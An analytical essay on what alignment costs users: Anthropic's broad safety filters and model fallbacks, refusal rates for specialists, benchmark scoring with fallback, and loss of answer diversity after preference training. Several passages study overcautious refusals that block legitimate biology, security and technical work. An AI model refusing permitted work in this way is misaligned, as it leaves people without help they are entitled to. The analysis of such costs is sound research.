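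The difference is greatest in cybersecurity. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials on a test based on flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. When the filters on Fable 5.1 detect this kind of work, they usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened so consistently on Anthropic's cyber tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. General users therefore don't get the newer model's advantage in this area, even though the capability is still in its parameters. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also refuses advanced cyber requests, so a low score on them would be poor evidence of what the model can do.

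Outside the restricted areas, the loss in performance is smaller but may not be zero. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that agents carry out on a command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of up to 2 points, so the gap is about as large as chance can plausibly explain. In the previous pair, Mythos 5 also scored higher than Fable 5, 45% to 42%. Anthropic doesn't give a cause, but the safeguards seem the likely one, particularly as some of the tasks involve computational biology. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, which scored 52.3%.

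Toolathlon, another test for agents, covers ordinary work such as office tasks, online shops and data analysis. In 11 of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, the fallback model did some or all of the work after a safety refusal. Filters ended another 4 trials, which Anthropic counted as failures. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%. If it had passed those 4 trials, it would have scored 79.0%, still below the 80.6% that Opus 5 scored with its filters off. Refusals and filters therefore explain less than half of the gap between the two models, unless the fallback model did much worse than Fable 5.1 would have on the trials it took over.

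### Anthropic's view of the cost

Anthropic has long counted unhelpfulness as a failure. In 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote that too much focus on avoiding harm can produce "safe" responses that don't meet the person's needs. The company's 2026 models almost never refuse harmless requests, which is consistent with that view.

Its filters follow a different policy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned them conservatively to release the model safely and quickly. It warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a mistaken one must be lower.

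A low average, however, can hide a high rate of interruption for one group of users. The security company CovertSwarm writes in *Claude Fable 5* that most office workers will barely notice the fallback, but "For anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." CovertSwarm has an interest in access to the model, but its point about averages is sound. Suppose security work makes up 4% of sessions. If filters interrupted 90% of those sessions and 1% of all others, the overall rate would be only 4.6%.

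Anthropic has since made the filters more precise. Fable 5.1 blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still calls the safeguards intentionally broad and advises against using either Fable model for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic thus accepts that the filters seriously hinder these researchers in exchange for a wider safety margin.

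### Scores "with fallback"

Switching models also complicates public rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models and combines the results in an Intelligence Index, gave Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback" 60 points in June 2026 and Opus 4.8 alone 56. The higher score reflects both models, because Opus 4.8 answered any request that Fable 5's filters blocked. Artificial Analysis lists the newer Claude Opus 5.5 as "max with fallback", which presumably means that the model used its highest reasoning setting and another model answered any blocked requests.

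Scoring a model together with its fallback is right for customers, since it measures what they will get, but it is a less reliable guide to the main model's own ability. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 points against 60 for Fable 5 with fallback. Opus 5 has fallbacks too, but not for biology. Its one-point lead could reflect greater ability or fewer interruptions, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

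Fable 5 with fallback also cost more than Opus 5, averaging $2.75 per index task compared with $2.03, according to Artificial Analysis. Most of that difference probably isn't due to refusals, but customers do pay for some blocked work. Anthropic charges for the Opus model's answer at that model's rates. If a filter interrupts an answer partway through, the user also pays for the part that has already appeared. For a few subjects, including biology, Anthropic charges for the request even when the filter stops it before the model has written anything. Anthropic says this helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

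### Setting refusals against gains

A user's overall gain or loss depends on how much alignment improves the answers they receive and how often they receive none. Suppose an unaligned model helps with 40% of legitimate requests. An aligned model helps with 75% of those it answers, but refuses a share $r$. The aligned model serves users better as long as

$$0.75\,(1 - r) > 0.40, \qquad \text{so} \quad r < 1 - \frac{0.40}{0.75} \approx 0.47$$

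The aligned model can refuse nearly half of legitimate requests before users would be better off with the unaligned model. Even the original Llama 2 fully refused only 38% of questions written to provoke refusals.

Suppose the aligned model refuses 1% of requests from 95% of users and 60% of requests from the other 5%, who are specialists. On average, it refuses about 4% of requests and helps with 72%, far more than the unaligned model does. But the specialists do worse than they would with no alignment, and their outcome depends heavily on what happens after a refusal.

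| What the specialist uses | Legitimate requests it helps with |
|---|---|
| Unaligned model | 40% |
| Aligned model that refuses 60% | 30% |
| The same model, with refused requests going to an older model that helps with half of them | 60% |
| Aligned model without refusals | 75% |

A fallback to the older model can turn the specialist's loss into a gain if that model is good enough and doesn't refuse the same requests. The specialist still ends up 15 points behind someone with unrestricted access, so whether alignment counts as a loss or a gain again depends on the baseline.

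The account favors the unaligned model by assuming that it handles a specialist's questions as well as anyone else's, though technical questions are often harder. If the unaligned model helped with only 25% of them, the aligned one would still help with more, even after refusing 60%. The account also treats every failure alike, though a user who gets a refusal knows at once to look elsewhere, while a bad answer may waste an afternoon before anyone notices the mistake.

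A model's refusal rate can understate how much refusals hurt users, because it gives every request the same weight. A biologist may get excellent help with emails and charts but none with her experiment. The model could refuse few of her requests and still be nearly useless for her main task.

### Who pays

Refusals most hurt people whose legitimate work resembles what the filters are meant to block. Anthropic's verification programs let some of them use a model with fewer restrictions. These programs probably help a biologist at a large company more than a student or an independent researcher, who will find it harder to prove who they are and what they are doing.

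Filters can also block requests from people who have no interest in a restricted subject. The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and remembered information, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block. Once the conversation has switched to an Opus model, it stays there until the user switches back, and the filter may then be triggered again if the original request is still in the conversation.

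When the filter blocks a response, people using Claude on the web see a notice and by default get another model's answer. People using a product built on the API get a fallback only if the developer has set one up. Otherwise the answer may stop, and a customer who has never heard of the filter will probably blame the product.

### Harm to other people

This comparison of gains and refusals counts only the effects on users with legitimate requests. When a refusal prevents a poisoning, most of the benefit goes to someone who may never have used the model. That doesn't help a chemistry teacher whose legitimate question was refused. Combining the effects on both groups could make a model appear to serve its users better because it protected strangers, or appear to be a bad idea because it inconvenienced users. The benefit to third parties should therefore be counted separately.

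Refusals can take a lot of time from legitimate users. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question. An answer would save 999 of them ten minutes each, and the last one plans to kill someone. If the model refuses them all, the legitimate users lose about 167 hours. That is a very small loss if the refusal would certainly prevent the murder, but the would-be killer may find the answer elsewhere. If a refusal stops only one such plan in a hundred, legitimate users lose nearly 17,000 hours for each life saved, or eight to nine years of full-time work. Many people would still accept that loss, but they would want to know whether one in a hundred was a realistic estimate.

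Keeping the entries apart also shows which refusals developers can eliminate without making anyone less safe. Refusing to talk about killing a Python process or winning at checkers protects nobody, so fixing such mistakes simply helps users. But loosening a filter on virology questions could help many researchers and still be a mistake if it helped one person start an outbreak.

Refusals can also harm third parties. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in source code, the form programmers write, because this mostly helps defenders, but it blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form computers run, because attackers more often work from those. Suppose a hospital depends on an old scanner whose manufacturer has closed and left no source code. A technician who wants to check the scanner's software for flaws needs the help that Anthropic blocks. If an attacker finds a flaw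 first, the refusal harms the patients as well as the technician.

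## What is lost when a model's answers become more alike

A loss of variety is harder for users to notice than a refusal, because they can't tell from a single answer that thousands of other people got nearly the same one. If thirty pupils each asked a model for the opening line of a ghost story, each might get a decent line, but the teacher who read all thirty would see that they described the same storm.

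For many requests, such as asking for the boiling point of water, nothing is lost when everyone gets the same answer. But some tasks need varied answers, such as choosing at random, playing against an opponent who adapts, writing something original, or simulating a diverse group of survey respondents. Variation between answers can also show that a model is unsure.

### How training on preferences narrows the choice

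The KL penalty should protect variety, since it charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution. To see how much protection it gives, we need to find the distribution that scores best once the penalty is included. With $p_0$ as the starting model and $p$ as the model in training, the RLHF objective for one prompt is

$$\sum_y p(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

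Now define a distribution that multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If we solve this for $r(y)$ and put the result into the first formula, it becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best the model can do. In the sourdough example, a $\beta$ of 1 would raise the share of answers from 25% to 48%.

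If raters like every answer equally, the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the best model is the starting model, with all its variety. But raters rarely like everything equally, and the formula magnifies small differences. If two story openings start out equally likely and raters prefer the first 55% of the time, its reward is 0.2 points higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best model writes the first opening 88% of the time.

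Some of these small differences don't reflect people's tastes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less well among answers that people rated about equally good than they did overall. Training can therefore favour one of several equally good answers because of an error in the reward model.

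A taste for familiar text narrows answers further. Suppose the reward is the quality of an answer, $q(y)$, plus a bonus for text that the starting model already finds likely, $\alpha \log p_0(y)$. The best model becomes

$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

When three equally good answers have starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha/\beta = 2$, training cubes each probability and rescales the results to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This raises the chance that two users get the same answer from 38% to 64%. Raters' preference for the more probable answer can be very weak and still have this effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, they would choose an answer that the starting model is twice as likely to give as the alternative only about 53% of the time.

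The 2025 paper that introduced Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, provides some evidence that raters have this taste. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which cites that paper, raters tended to favour answers that were more probable under base models, even among equally correct answers. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove this bias.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may never reach, and the value of 2 for $\alpha/\beta$ is only an illustration. Experiments are needed to measure how much narrowing happens in practice.

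### Random numbers

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four aligned models made from it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained one of the four. The Tülu 3 project trained the other three: one on demonstrations only, one on demonstrations and then comparisons, and one with its full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. The comparisons stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

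The researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base models came closest to an even spread, though they still produced 7 most often. The aligned models favoured 7 much more strongly, and Meta's aligned model gave it most of the time. By a standard measure, the aligned models were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models, or more.

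People who try to pick a random number also favour 7, so the base models probably learned this bias from human text. Alignment training then seems to have strengthened it, much as one would expect from the formula, although raters can't have judged many random numbers.

Developers can spread out a model's next-token probabilities by raising a setting called temperature. West and Potts raised it for the 8-billion-parameter aligned models until their probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The aligned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the shifted probability went to text that wasn't a number from 0 to 10.

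When asked for ten numbers in a row, the aligned models did better at using each number equally often, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four were more even than the base model. But they avoided repeating numbers. Only about one in 650 random sequences of ten draws from eleven numbers has no repeats, yet zero was the most common number of repeats for every aligned model. The base models most often produced three repeats, as did a real random number generator.

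Anyone who needs a random number can get one from a program, so by itself this loss matters little in practice. Predictability does more harm when it affects a decision.

### Games against an opponent who adapts

In rock paper scissors, a player who usually plays rock will lose to anyone who notices. The best strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games against a program that read the model's probabilities and played the move that beat its most likely choice. They also tested hide and seek, in which the model picked a hiding place each round and the program searched the most likely one.

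The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, demonstrations only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, demonstrations and comparisons | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
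| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's aligned model | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models did best in every column, but they were far from random and lost more rounds of rock paper scissors than they won. Training on demonstrations alone reduced performance less than training that also used comparisons, except in hide and seek at 8 billion parameters, where Meta's model did slightly better. The aligned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do.

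Few opponents can read a model's probabilities directly, but they can run the model many times and see what it does. If a car buyer lets a popular assistant negotiate for her, the dealer can run the same assistant a thousand times beforehand to learn how it usually responds to a low offer. An agent that can run code could make itself less predictable by using a random number to choose among several good replies, if it recognises that it should. West and Potts add that being worse at mixed strategies may make models safer, because agents would often use these strategies in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

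### Original poems and pleasant ones

To test creative writing, the same researchers asked three of the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. They took five poems per topic from each model. People then compared random pairs on originality, pleasantness or overall preference, in twelve contests of 60 comparisons each.

The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and never the most pleasant one. It won only one of the four preference contests, and its poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15. Preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), so training on such preferences probably encourages pleasant poems.

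The aligned models' poems were also very alike. One aligned model wrote five poems about coffee. Three began "Rich aroma fills the air", and the other two shared a different first line. All five of its poems about sleep began with "Softly".

This is a small study of models from 2024. If the three models were equally original, any given one would win all four contests by chance about once in 81 tries. Judging each model by its best poem favours a model whose poems vary a lot in quality. That test suits a magazine editor who will read fifteen poems and print one, but someone who wants a verse for a birthday card will probably be happier with the aligned model.

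### Standing in for a population

Some researchers want to replace survey respondents with language models, which requires the simulated people to differ from one another as real people do. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tested ten open models on two tasks for which human data was available.

In one task, participants chose which of 88 colours they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", and did so twice for each word. The repetition shows whether two people's choices differ more than one person's two choices do. If they don't, the group's answers could have come from one person answering repeatedly. In the other task, participants judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

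The researchers simulated individuals by raising the temperature or by adding different text to the prompt, such as a description of a person. On the colour task, no model's answers came close to varying as much as the human group's, and the aligned versions' answers varied about as much as those of their unaligned counterparts, or less. Google's Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied the temperature. On the similarity task, only a few unaligned models reached the human level. Adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt increased variety more than adding descriptions of people did.

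Alignment made simulated populations more uniform, but most of them would still have been unrealistic without it. Earlier work also found that base models predicted human behaviour somewhat better than their further-trained versions. A pollster who simulates a thousand voters with an aligned model may in effect be polling a few voters many times, and the usual margin of error for a thousand people would then be far too small.

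### Similar answers from different models

Switching between assistants may not restore much variety either. Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted every answer into numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity of pairs on a scale where 1 means the same and unrelated texts score near 0. Among the 25 models they report in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

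Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores make the models look more alike than they are. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a style even if their ideas differ, so they score higher than answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1. When the researchers compared only answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the typical score was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of answer pairs scored above 0.8, even under a sampling method designed to increase variety. The effect is therefore real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

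The critics also found that models give similar answers. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. In a set of answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% made the same comparison. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the example overstates how similar the models' metaphors are in general.

Neither study can show how much of this similarity alignment causes, because neither compares aligned models with their base models. Jiang and colleagues list shared pretraining data, memorised text and alignment among the possible causes. People might also choose the river, which has been a metaphor for time since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people as a baseline but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

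### Confidence and repeated answers

Sharpening a model's probabilities also makes them a less reliable guide to whether its answers are right. Suppose the three answers from the earlier calculation are possible answers to a factual question, and the starting model is well calibrated, so they are right 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If the model picks answers with these probabilities, it will be right 38% of the time, and the average probability it gives its chosen answer will also be 38%. After training has changed the probabilities to 78%, 17% and 5%, it will be right 45% of the time, but the average probability of its chosen answer will be 64%. The model has become both more accurate and overconfident, although it has learned nothing about the question.

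OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that its calibration was clearly worse after further training. The 2026 review of calibration research mentioned earlier describes the same pattern in models generally.

If a model's stated probabilities are unreliable, one can instead ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested whether alignment undermines this method too. Liu collected ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped those whose wording overlapped enough. Ten completely different answers would form ten groups.

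| Model | Questions with all ten answers in one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3 14B, aligned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| After demonstrations | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| After demonstrations and DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| After demonstrations (Tülu 3) | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| After the full Tülu 3 recipe | 0.5% | 9.31 |

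The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the training recipe. Liu attributes the collapse mainly to preference training, but in the Mistral models, training on demonstrations reduced the average number of groups by about as much as DPO did. Qwen3 had the largest drop in the table, but we can't tell which training stage caused it because Alibaba hasn't released the intermediate version.

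The full Tülu 3 model kept nearly all of its base model's variety here, but a model trained with the same recipe was among the most predictable in West and Potts's games. A model can vary its wording and still make the same choice every time, so a developer who checks only one kind of variety may miss the loss of another.

Short answers also exaggerate the effect, and the main test cut answers off at 40 tokens. In a comparison on 50 questions, all ten of Qwen3's answers fell into one group for 32% of questions at that limit, but for 8% when the limit was 200 tokens. The base model's share stayed near zero.

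Repetition is often a sign that an answer is right. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, an aligned model explained ten times out of ten that they pass harmlessly through the body. But a method that estimates uncertainty from how much the answers differ gives no warning when all ten are the same and wrong. For 40% of the full set of 790 questions, all the answers fell into a single group, so agreement can't separate right answers from wrong ones among those questions. Across all the questions, the method gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one about 55% of the time, where 50% would be chance. A measure based on the model's token probabilities in a single answer needed less computation and did slightly better, at 60%, but was still weak.

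Asking the model directly whether its answers were true gave worse results. It judged 89.7% of them to be true, but only 41.9% were correct. Liu gives no such figure for a base model, and TruthfulQA's questions are designed to invite common mistakes, so this result doesn't show how much of the overconfidence comes from alignment.

Token probabilities were more useful on school mathematics. Keeping only the half of answers with the lowest uncertainty raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. But keeping only the shortest half raised it to 96.0%, so answer length was an even better predictor of errors.

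Liu is an independent researcher working alone. The models were compressed and had 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading assistants.

### Fewer bad answers, and several answers in one

A drop in variety can be an improvement. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that the apparent loss arises largely because aligned models produce less text that is irrelevant or unhelpful, which counts as variety in most measures, and because they give longer answers that combine information from several of the base model's answers.

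Say five people ask what to do with leftover rice. A base model might tell one to fry it, one to make soup and one to make a pudding, then give the fourth a list of rice varieties and the fifth an advertisement. An aligned model gives all five the same list of three dishes. Its answers are much more alike, but each person gets three useful suggestions instead of one or none.

Lake and colleagues also found that a base model could produce answers like an aligned model's when its prompt included examples and rough hints about the content. They found little evidence that alignment suppresses useful information. But the hints gave away part of the answer, so the base model's answers are better evidence that it can express the same content than that it would have thought of it without hints.

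Their explanation fits requests for facts and advice well, including many of the TruthfulQA questions. It also fits part of brainstorming, where a user can choose from a list. It doesn't work for tasks that call for a single choice, such as making a move in a game or picking one of eleven numbers at random, because listing every option doesn't complete the task. Removing bad answers can't explain the preference for 7 either, because West and Potts had discarded every output that wasn't a valid number.

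Poetry falls in between. Aligned models may well write fewer bad poems, but that doesn't explain why five poems about sleep should all start the same way. In survey simulation, a single answer such as "60% would agree" could in principle describe the whole spread of opinion, but a researcher who needs a thousand separate respondents can't use it.

Combining answers can hide a loss of variety, as the metaphors about time show. Of the 750 responses that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, 132 offered several metaphors, and most of the rarer ideas came from these. The variety across all the responses was equivalent to about six equally common metaphors, but among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, it was equivalent to fewer than two.

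Developers sometimes accept less variety in return for another benefit. Kirk and others found in 2023 that RLHF handled unfamiliar requests better than training on demonstrations did, but produced less varied answers. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) extended that comparison to newer methods, using the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Training on demonstrations again lost the most factual accuracy on unfamiliar requests. But the methods scored about the same on an average of three measures of variety, and only one of those measures showed clearer differences. The loss of variety that accompanies better generalisation may therefore depend on how researchers measure variety.

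### Asking for variety

If a prompt can restore variety to a model's answers, the model has not lost the ability to produce it. Verbalized Sampling prompts a model to write several answers and give a probability for each. A program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities.

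A preference for typical text should do less harm when a model is asked for a list of five jokes instead of one, because a typical list contains five different jokes, while the most typical single joke is always the same. According to Liu, the method's inventors found that preference training had cut a measure of diversity from 20.8% to 10.8%, and that their prompt recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

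Most of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for a list of answers, rather than from asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gave models simple questions and measured how much of the set of possible answers they covered. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when asked for all the answers and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. The stated probabilities are still useful when a program has to choose one item, as in a game, but they may not match how often the model would have given each answer.

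Rewording a request also helps, within limits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings of their request for metaphors, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled. They didn't assess the quality of the new metaphors.

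Developers can also address the problem in training, by keeping rare but high-quality answers in the training data or rewarding novelty alongside usefulness (*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, 2026). Further training doesn't always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models' answers start out more varied than the human answers they should match, and that training on examples can correct too much variety as well as too little.

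Individual users have little reason to ask for variety, because their own answer is usually fine even if the group as a whole ends up with fewer ideas. The same paper cites one study in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike, and another in which co-writing with InstructGPT made essays less varied.

For this reason, Jiang and colleagues want training to preserve variety by default, so that users don't have to choose the right settings to get it. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies could get some of the same benefit without retraining, by changing a model's standing instructions or rewording requests before the model receives them.
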